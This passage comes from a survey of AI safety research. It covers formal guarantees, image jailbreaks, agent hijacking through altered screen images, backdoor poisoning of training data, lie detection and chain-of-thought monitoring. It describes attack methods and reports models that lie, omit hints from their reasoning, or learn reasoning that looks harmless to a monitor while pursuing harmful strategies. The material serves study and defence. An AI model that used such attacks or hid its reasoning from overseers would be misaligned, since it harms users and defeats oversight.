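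In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of applications in areas such as energy, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. It said it might extend a few existing projects. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

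By late November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. In early December, it was accepting further proposals on a rolling basis. The gatekeeper is no longer the main goal. Ammann writes that an international agreement to require one is now less likely to be reached in time.

### Can anyone write down the world?

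The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can supply the world model or the specification for an open setting. For example, a certificate that a robot will reach its destination can be correct, but the robot won't arrive if someone locks a door on its route. Better mathematics won't help, because the model doesn't include the locked door.

The chance that the model behind a proof is wrong can be much larger than the risk the proof allows. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of disaster is at most one in a million if the model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, and lowering the proven bound to one in a billion would hardly change it.

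Writing the specification is at least as difficult. An engineer can require a grid controller to keep the frequency between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. But a chatbot's developer can't list every piece of text that would help a poisoner, and the same text might be harmless in a chemistry lesson. This is a harder version of the problem Huang and colleagues had with photographs. Skalse and Abate's theory of rewards deals with the related problem that a reward can fail to express what its designer wants.

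One reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. If the robot's chance of moving forward is only known to lie between 70% and 80%, we can assume the worst case in the proof. V then falls by at least 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per step on average, and the bound rises from 20 steps to 25. This works well for uncertain probabilities but doesn't account for locked doors, unless the range is wide enough to include no movement at all, in which case the proof can't bound the number of steps.

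Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs, so that a simpler backup controller can take over if observations don't fit the model. For example, a robot that has pushed at a door for a minute could stop and call someone. This handles surprises better, but the system needs a safe state it can reach in time, and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop.

Ammann accepts that once AI does most of the proving, people will have to place their trust in the specifications. She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases in them, and ways to involve the people affected by the risks. That could produce better specifications for a grid or a clinical trial, but it is much less clear how it would produce one for a general assistant.

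The replies are strongest for software, where the programming language already gives each instruction a precise meaning. There is also some practical evidence from an earlier American programme, in which researchers put formally verified software on real systems, including a manned helicopter, and it withstood sustained attack. ARIA says it moved its programme to cybersecurity because AI is progressing quickly and the threat is urgent, but the objection is also weaker there.

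One aim of ARIA's new projects is to contain AI agents, which could give some protection without specifying good behaviour in general. Engineers might prove that the software around an agent never lets it open a file or contact a website outside an approved list. They wouldn't need a model of the agent's neural network, because the proof would hold whatever the agent tried to do. But the proof wouldn't cover harm the agent could do with the access it has, such as sending a damaging email if the list includes an email service.

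## How well do AI systems withstand misleading images?

AI systems withstand misleading images poorly when the attacker can inspect the model. Researchers, including members of the Torr Vision Group, have succeeded in most attempts to make openly available models break their rules and to misdirect agents built on them. Closed models, which attackers can use but not inspect, have held up better, although by 2026 researchers could often make them mistake one picture for another. Mathematical guarantees cover either very small changes to an image or a narrow range of topics.

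### Voting over noisy copies

The group first worked on this problem with image classifiers, using randomised smoothing, the method that takes a vote over many noisy copies of a photograph. A small change to the photograph hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much. If the winning label gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB, no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

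radius = (s/2) × (z(pA) − z(pB))

Here s is the noise level, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. At that distance, the two labels could be tied at 50% each.

A radius of 0.64 is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture by the same amount can move each by about three of the 255 brightness steps. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the limit is less than half a step. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, so this certificate doesn't cover that change.

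More noise would give a larger radius if the votes stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify. If engineers double s to 1 and the vote narrows to 70% against 30%, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

### What ANCER added

Ordinary smoothing certifies a sphere around the photograph, so the nearest image with a different label limits the radius in every direction. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), a project by Oxford and the Saudi university KAUST, gave each colour value its own noise level, so the certified region can extend further in some directions than in others.

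For example, suppose a classifier is sensitive to the pixels of a road sign but not to the sky behind it. If the noise is 0.5 on the sign and 2 on the sky, and the vote is 90% to 10%, the certificate allows a change of 0.64 to the sign alone or 2.56 to the sky alone. ANCER searches for the noise levels that give each photograph the largest certified region, and aims to keep the best ordinary sphere inside that region.

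The table compares methods on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. It gives the percentage that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified sphere of at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Same noise for every photograph | One noise level chosen per photograph | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 59 | 70 |
| 1 | 41 | 46 | 62 |
| 2 | 19 | 24 | 42 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | 29 |

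Because ANCER chooses the noise separately for each photograph, an attacker's altered photograph would get its own noise levels, and the proof for the original doesn't automatically apply to it. ANCER therefore has to store every region it certifies and compare each new photograph with them. The comparison takes longer as more regions are stored, and the answers can depend on the order in which photographs arrive. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 147 seconds on average, compared with 110 for ordinary smoothing. Eiras and colleagues recommend the method for offline uses where speed isn't critical.

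### Why a picture can get past a refusal

Smoothing is much less useful for chatbots, because their answers don't come from a fixed list of labels and an attacker who wants forbidden help can upload any picture, not just a slightly altered one.

Many vision-language models consist of a language model with a vision component attached. The vision component turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes alongside those for words. Written prompts draw on a fixed vocabulary, so they can produce only some of the model's possible internal states. Pictures can vary almost continuously, so if the developer taught the model to refuse harmful requests using only written examples, a picture may produce states that this training never covered. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare an image input to a direct change to the model's internal numbers in *Understanding Adversarial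 Transfer*.

Image inputs also complicate Li and Gal's plan to train only against states that real prompts can reach, by making more states reachable. A filter that checks only the user's text will miss anything harmful in the picture.

Early tests on a closed model didn't show this weakness. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues, including Torr (2024), collected 1,445 harmful questions and tested 11 models with 29 text-based and three image-based jailbreak methods. The table shows the percentage of answers classified as harmful by Llama Guard, a model that detects harmful text.

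| Model | No attack | Image-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.7 | 34.1 to 36.7 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 to 25.9 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.3 to 34.9 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 8.4 to 16.4 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 to 14.5 |
| GPT-4V | 0 | 0 to 0.07 |

The 0.07% success rate against GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, represents a single question. One text-based method succeeded more often against GPT-4, at 2.4%, so images were no more dangerous than text in this test. But two of the three image methods left the harmful question in plain text, where GPT-4V could recognise and refuse it. The researchers had also prepared those images on MiniGPT-4, a much weaker model. GPT-4V resisted three existing methods, but this doesn't show that its image input was safe.

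### The ATLAS Challenge

Competitions give better evidence about determined attackers because participants can adapt. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the ATLAS Challenge 2025, in which 86 teams tried to jailbreak vision-language models with combinations of pictures and text. Torr was one of many organisers.

In the first phase, the teams received 180 harmful requests in six categories and attacked two open models that they could inspect fully, Qwen2-VL (about 7 billion weights) and InternVL2 (about 8 billion). Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful and relevant to the request, and a team's score was its average success rate. The best team scored 96.95% and the twentieth scored 50%.

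Those twenty teams advanced to a second phase, which had harder categories of request and an additional model they couldn't inspect. The 19 valid scores ranged from 17% to 93.56%. Success in the first phase was a poor guide to success in the second. The first-phase winner fell to ninth place with 66%, and the eventual winner had tied for fourteenth in the first phase.

Ying and colleagues describe the final score as an average over the three models that also took some account of how well the attacks transferred. If it was a plain average, the winner must have succeeded on at least 80% of requests to the closed model, even with perfect scores on the other two. That is far above the near-zero rates for GPT-4V, but the two studies used different models, requests and judges. The result is also weak evidence about the best-protected commercial systems, since the closed model may have had weak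 safeguards.

### Agents that read the screen

A jailbreak normally comes from the user. An agent that reads a screen is also exposed to strangers, who only need to get a picture in front of it. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested this in Windows Agent Arena, a simulated Windows computer with 154 tasks for agents. The main agent they tested had three parts:

- A screen parser that marks the buttons, text and pictures in a screenshot.
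- A Llama 3.2 vision-language model with 11 billion weights, which decides what to do.
- Software that carries out the decision.

Researchers placed an altered picture in the desktop background or in a social media post, where it took up about a seventh of the screen. An attack counted as successful only if the agent produced exactly the program the attacker wanted. One target program exhausted the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website.

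Pictures prepared for a single screen never worked on a different one. The researchers then prepared pictures for many requests and screens, and tested them in conditions the pictures hadn't been prepared for. The ranges in the table cover the two harmful programs and, in the first two rows, both locations. The columns differ in how randomly the model chose its words.

| What was new | Success with no randomness | Success with the most randomness |
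|---|---|---|
| The request and the screen | 100% | 75% to 90% |
| The request, the screen and the parser | 40% to 98% | 24% to 71% |
| The request and the screen, after the agent had browsed to the post | 42% to 67% | 38% to 45% |

The column without randomness is probably closer to real use, because at the most random setting the agent failed to reach the social media site in four out of five runs. Other conditions favoured the attacker, since the altered post always appeared first in the feed and no icon covered the altered part of the desktop.

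The attack's success depended heavily on the model. One picture prepared for three Llama models succeeded at least 92% of the time on each, but it failed on a fourth Llama model. Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and it assumes that many people would use a model the attacker had prepared for.

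Extra reasoning may not help AI systems withstand misleading images. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats* describes experiments by Wu and colleagues in which changing less than 5% of a web page's pixels misdirected agents 67% of the time.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in some configurations, attacks succeeded more often when the agent reviewed its own work or explored several plans, because the altered content had more chances to influence it.

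### Checking the action or cleaning the picture

As one defence, Aichberger and colleagues propose a separate checker that receives only the user's request and the agent's next action. An altered image can't mislead the checker directly because it never processes the screenshot. If the user asked for a news summary and the agent is about to run a program that fills the memory, the mismatch is obvious. It would be harder to spot an agent opening the wrong website during a task that involves opening websites.

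Another defence is to clean the image before the model processes it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use an image-generating model to remove the noise. As in smoothing, the system can clean several copies and combine the results, but this does not produce a certificate.

The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose one of five products on a shopping page. An attacker had visibly altered the photograph of a wrong product. With the best-performing fast purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85% of 60 attacked pages, and its accuracy on ordinary pages fell by only 3 percentage points. With simpler treatments that reduced accuracy on ordinary pages no more than this, such as mild JPEG compression, it chose correctly on at most 40% of attacked pages. Stronger compression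 raised this to 68% but reduced accuracy on ordinary pages by 7.5 points.

Cleaning an image can also destroy text the agent needs to read. When the researchers shrank photographs to the purifier's usual size, accuracy on questions about text in them fell by about 36 points. When they kept the original size and took a vote over 20 cleaned copies, accuracy fell by 4 points.

The 85% figure is for attackers who didn't know about the purifier. Attackers can often regain much of their success rate once they know about a defence. In an earlier experiment that Lin and colleagues cite, JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate from 93% to 22%, but attackers who prepared for the compression succeeded 53% of the time.

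### Do these images work on closed models?

Alasdair Paren, a co-author of the agent study, says that poor transfer makes image attacks "largely infeasible against closed frontier systems for now". He made the comment in the University of Oxford's announcement of Bibi and Torr's grant to study transfer. The failure on the fourth Llama model supports his claim, since closed systems probably differ from an attacker's practice model much more than that Llama model did.

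Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. Two models can give the same answers while representing information differently inside. A change to the input itself affects both in the same way, but a change to one model's internal numbers may mean something else in the other. In their simplest case, the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's. If each representation contains H numbers, the average strength of the transferred attack, as a fraction of the original and ignoring its direction, is approximately:

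√(2/(πH))

For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction. But real models aren't random rotations of each other, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes reuse the same vision component. Gupta and colleagues found that image jailbreaks could transfer between models whose internal representations were similar enough. An attacker who found a good substitute for a closed model might therefore overcome poor transfer.

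Results from 2026 also qualify Paren's claim. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that jailbreak images prepared on an open model worked on three older closed models between 17% and 35% of the time on average. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested attacks meant to make a model mistake one picture for another. It used 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6), and the attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on average. In selected examples from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), closed models described a picture of a pizza as elephants.

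Making a model mistake a pizza for elephants is much easier than the hijacking in the agent study, because a wrong description can take many forms, while a harmful program may have to be exact. The longer program in that study had 52 tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a picture gave each correct token a 90% chance on an unfamiliar model, the whole program would appear only about 0.4% of the time.

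Paren's claim therefore remains plausible for attacks that make an agent run a particular program. It is less reassuring for agents that act on what a picture shows. A shopping agent that mistakes one product for another may buy the wrong one without running any malicious code.

### Keeping a model on its subject

Another approach is to limit what a model can output, whatever the input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, developed this for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. Torr and Bibi were among the authors. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model that has trained only on text about the permitted subject:

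1. The main model proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system compares L(y | x), the probability that the main model gives this answer, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives it without access to the prompt.
3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the user receives the answer. N is its length in tokens, and k sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

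An answer can get through only if it passes the test in step 3, and it has at most T chances. So for every possible prompt:

probability of giving answer y ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y)

Suppose k is 5, T is 1 and an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide. The bound is (32 × 0.01)^20, or about one in eight billion. For a medical answer with a probability of 0.1 per token, the bound exceeds 1 and so imposes no limit.

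No prompt can raise this bound, because the guide never receives the prompt. The guarantee therefore covers every input, unlike smoothing, which protects only a small region around one photograph. Emde and colleagues tested the guarantee only on text, but the proof would also hold if the prompt included an altered picture.

However, the system rejects some good answers. The medical test used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights as the main model and a guide with 184 million. The main model alone scored 73.4% on a standard set of medical questions. With a bound of one in 100,000 on each off-topic answer in the test set, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a bound of one in 10 billion it fell to 47.7%. The developer also has to train the guide and run it on every answer.

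The bound applies to each off-topic answer separately. Emde and colleagues consider a system that receives ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and suggest a bound of about one in a billion to keep forbidden answers to roughly one a year. That is low enough for any single answer, but if every request were an attack, a thousand different forbidden answers could together appear up to 315 times a year. At the looser bound of one in 100,000, a single forbidden answer could appear about 3,150 times a year in the worst case. Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so the researchers check the bound on a sample.

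An answer can also be on topic but wrong. Emde and colleagues say the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice could pass. The guide also ignores context. In their example, a tax chatbot correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often a tax report is due, but the same answer might pass if the user asks how often to shower. An agent would have the same problem with actions, since deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it but harmful if a picture on the screen caused it.

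## Can a language model's training data and stated reasoning be trusted?

Developers can't fully trust a language model's training data or its stated reasoning. A few hundred malicious documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and the reasoning a model writes out often omits what determined its answer. But developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and the written reasoning can still help them detect when the model is lying.

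### How 250 documents plant a backdoor

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish text there to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, as earlier research had assumed. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers came mainly from AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and OATML. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger, then several hundred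 random tokens. A successful attack made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The table compares the smallest and largest models, and its last row shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data.

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
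|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. If the number of documents an attack needs stays nearly constant, larger training sets make the attack easier, because they give the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

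The gibberish backdoor makes the model briefly useless rather than dangerous. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It made Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, and it is less clear how easily an attacker could reach it.

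The study therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages could make an AI agent steal files. A more complex behaviour might take many more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic safety training. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The largest model in the study was also far smaller than some open models, which now have about a trillion weights.

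### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also use a model's dependence on its training data as a defence, by removing documents they don't want it to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, AISI and OATML, tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. It focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Most earlier safeguards for these models suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, and an attacker can usually undo them with a few hundred steps of retraining.

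Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which are about 92% of the total.
2. A small language model classifies the remaining documents and removes those that seem to contain dangerous knowledge.

The second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which came to more than 8% of the data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects, but no better than chance on a test of dangerous biology in which they could not compare the possible answers.

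The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the best earlier safeguards had. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which scrambles a model's internal numbers when it processes dangerous topics.

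This protection is limited in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone with those resources could probably continue. O'Brien and colleagues reply that suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. Their research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the passages containing the answers. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so if the difficult part is combining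 many papers. Circuit breaking did stop models from using the passages, so the two methods work better together. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the difference arises because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, while a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful task.

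This kind of filter would do little against the backdoor, since a list of biological terms wouldn't flag random gibberish. Even a filter designed to find poisoned documents would have to be extremely accurate, because if it caught 99% of them, an attacker could still get 250 through by planting 25,000.

### Models that learn from earlier models

Language models now write much of the text on the web, so new models learn partly from the output of older ones. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov, Yarin Gal and colleagues argued that this can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses some of the variety in the original data and quality eventually deteriorates.

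Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a rare word, and each new model trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those sentences contains the word. If that happens, no later model can learn it.

Other researchers have replied that developers don't have to throw away human text. If the original 1,000 sentences stay in the training set, the word can become rarer or more common but can't disappear. This is a good reply for text that developers already have, but it helps less with new subjects if models write most of what appears about them.

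People also tend to share the model answers that worked, rather than a random sample. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, again including Gal, studied the effect of this selection in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025). They gave a model with 4 billion weights 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the solutions and discarded the wrong ones. The researchers then trained the next generation of the model on the correct solutions from this and all earlier generations, and repeated the process.

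After five generations, the model solved about three times as many puzzles of two kinds and five times as many of the third. It also found longer solutions. In the block puzzles, most of the original model's solutions had at most 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35.

Nobody gave the model a reward, but Corrêa and colleagues prove that the process is a form of reinforcement learning. A basic reinforcement learning method changes the weights like this, where r(y) is the reward for output y:

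change in weights = average of r(y) × (the change that makes y more likely)

If r(y) is 1 for outputs people keep and 0 for outputs they discard, the discarded outputs contribute nothing to the average, leaving ordinary training on the kept outputs. The public's choices about what to share therefore act as a reward that no developer designed.

Suppose a model gives confident answers half the time and cautious answers half the time, and people are twice as likely to share the confident ones. If each new model trains only on shared answers and copies their proportions, confident answers rise to 67% in the next generation, then 80%, then 89%. This could work against safety training that teaches the model to admit uncertainty.

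The experiment shows that the mechanism can be powerful under favourable conditions. The checker never made a mistake, whereas people share plenty of wrong answers. The researchers also measured progress on the same puzzles that supplied the training material. Outside the experiment, shared answers are only part of a much larger training set. Corrêa and colleagues say selection might delay model collapse, but they don't know whether it would prevent it.

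### Catching a lie with unrelated questions

Developers can't check everything a model learns, so they may want to question the model itself, but it might not answer honestly. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built an early lie detector for language models. The group was mostly at Oxford and included Gal. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. Semantic entropy can miss such lies because a model can repeat the same one every time.

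The detector needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't need to know the truth:

1. After a suspected lie, ask the model a fixed set of 48 yes/no questions that have nothing to do with it. Return to the same point in the conversation before each question, so that the answers don't affect each other.
2. Give each "yes" a weight and add up the weights, plus a constant, to get a score s.
3. Calculate the probability of a lie as 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

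The researchers chose the weights using examples in which they had told GPT-3.5 to lie or be honest. Some questions were about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Others were simple factual questions or nonsense, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" Asking "Did you just lie?" did not help, because GPT-3.5 never admitted lying.

The table gives the detector's AUROC on kinds of lie it hadn't trained on. As before, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

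| Kind of lie | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Lies on new topics | Over 0.99 |
| Lies about one chosen topic | 0.98 |
| Lies by four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Lies by five versions of LLaMA 7B trained to lie | 0.46 to 1.00 |
| Lies told to achieve a goal, such as selling a phone | 0.76 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.42 |

The last figure rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of only its answers. But the detector did best when the model had been told or trained to lie, and worse on the lies that would matter most in practice.

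The detector's score also closely matched how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It seems to detect a tendency to lie rather than a particular lie. It can therefore raise a false alarm about a model that has been told to lie but hasn't yet, or miss a lie if the model is told to be truthful afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues couldn't explain why the nonsense questions worked.

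### Harder tests for lie detectors

Three years later, detectors of this kind failed a harder test. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, pointed out that a model trained to say something false may not be lying, because the training may have changed what it believes or taught it an automatic response. The AISI researchers therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning. One model concluded that its user was a woman and used feminine grammar when it translated her words into French. When she asked whether it knew her gender, it said it had no information.

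Two earlier kinds of detector, including one based on unrelated questions, had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.50. A new detector that uses a model's internal numbers reached 0.65.

The result was more encouraging when the researchers told models to lie. They tested 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, and all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. So the detectors probably didn't fail just because models had become too capable. Lies that a model learns in training seem to be harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction.

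Detectors also learn to recognise particular kinds of lie rather than lying in general. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples and trained models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without this training, but some of the scenarios contained an explicit instruction to lie, which is easy to spot in a transcript. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter of them changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review them.

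A more natural test would use models that nobody trained to lie for an experiment. A team that includes Samuel Marks and Neel Nanda (2026) uses open models from Chinese developers, which censor political subjects. The Qwen3 models, for example, often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they have the knowledge. Developers can also try to make models more honest instead of detecting their lies. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that encourage honesty and training on general examples that discourage deception were the best of the methods they compared.

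Some false explanations may not be lies. In one of Hopkins and colleagues' tests, a star next to an answer led the model to choose it, but the model's explanation never mentioned the star. They suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no information about why the model chose the answer. If so, the model isn't lying, and a lie detector can't reveal the real reason for its choice.

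### Does the reasoning explain the answer?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, Barez, Wu and colleagues argue that people trust models' written reasoning too much. Fazl Barez's co-authors include Adel Bibi, Alasdair Paren and Yoshua Bengio. By the paper's definition, a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) is faithful only if its steps are sound, affect the answer and include every relevant cause.

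They collected evidence that models often fail this standard:

- When researchers arranged example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position on new questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.
- When researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt, models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.
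- A model calculated one side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the mistake.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of about that size. When asked how it had done it, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

One likely cause is that a neural network performs many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of steps, so the text can describe only some of those calculations. Training a model to solve problems in writing also doesn't necessarily reward it for describing its own computation accurately.

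Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 treat them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI and 63% among papers on autonomous systems, although these groups contained only 42 and 27 papers. In their example, a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies her as a road sign, and its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead, so engineers who believed the text would look for the wrong fault.

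Barez and colleagues suggest checking a step in a model's stated reasoning by changing or deleting it and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the step probably mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model may reach √144 = 12 both by calculation and from memory, so deleting the calculation might not change the answer even though the model had used it.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the tests that use hints, arguing that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint can still accurately describe the rest of the reasoning, so it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

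This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", and it weakens the claim that the written steps are mostly invented. But it is less reassuring to someone who needs to know about the hint. If a hospital's model recommends a drug because of an advertisement in its prompt, an explanation that accurately describes the patient's symptoms but omits the advertisement leaves out the most important fact. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports that models systematically underreport hints, based on a study of over 9,000 test cases.

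### Reading the reasoning for warnings

Written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even when it doesn't fully explain an answer. A monitor only needs a sign that something is wrong, and a model that has to work through a difficult plan in writing may reveal one. Barez and colleagues object to treating chains of thought as sufficient evidence without further checks, not to using them.

The 2026 AISI study gives some support to monitoring models' reasoning. A language model judge that read the 13 models' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the best detector that didn't read it. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm the models' hidden beliefs, which favoured a judge that reads it. Their result shows that a judge can recognise a lie when the reasoning reveals it, but it doesn't show that a dishonest model's reasoning will usually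 do so.

Finding no problem in a model's reasoning is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a hint sways 200 out of 1,000 answers, and the model mentions it in a quarter of those cases. The reasoning for the other 950 answers doesn't mention the hint, but the hint swayed 150 of them. Finding no mention of the hint therefore lowers the chance that it affected an answer only from 20% to about 16%.

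Sampling more chains of thought might help. If each had an independent 25% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of ten mentioned it. In practice the chains won't be independent, and a model may omit the hint every time.

Developers can also ruin a model's stated reasoning as a source of evidence. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. Developers who want to rely on monitoring therefore have a strong reason not to train the model to satisfy the monitor.

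False alarms limit what a monitor can do by itself. If 1% of a model's answers are lies, and a judge is right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers, fewer than one in twenty of its warnings will be about a real lie. Those warnings could still help investigators decide which conversations to read. But the judge is nowhere near accurate enough to justify a claim such as "we are 95% sure that this model has no hidden goal", which Cooney and colleagues say current detectors can't support. They see testing detectors on models trained specifically to evade them as an important next step.

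## Do tests of language models measure what they claim?

Many tests of language models only partly measure what they claim to. A high score can reflect memorised answers or luck, and a model that does well when tested alone may be little help to the people who use it. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have examined how benchmarks are built and run experiments in which people talk to the models.

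### What a school mathematics score shows

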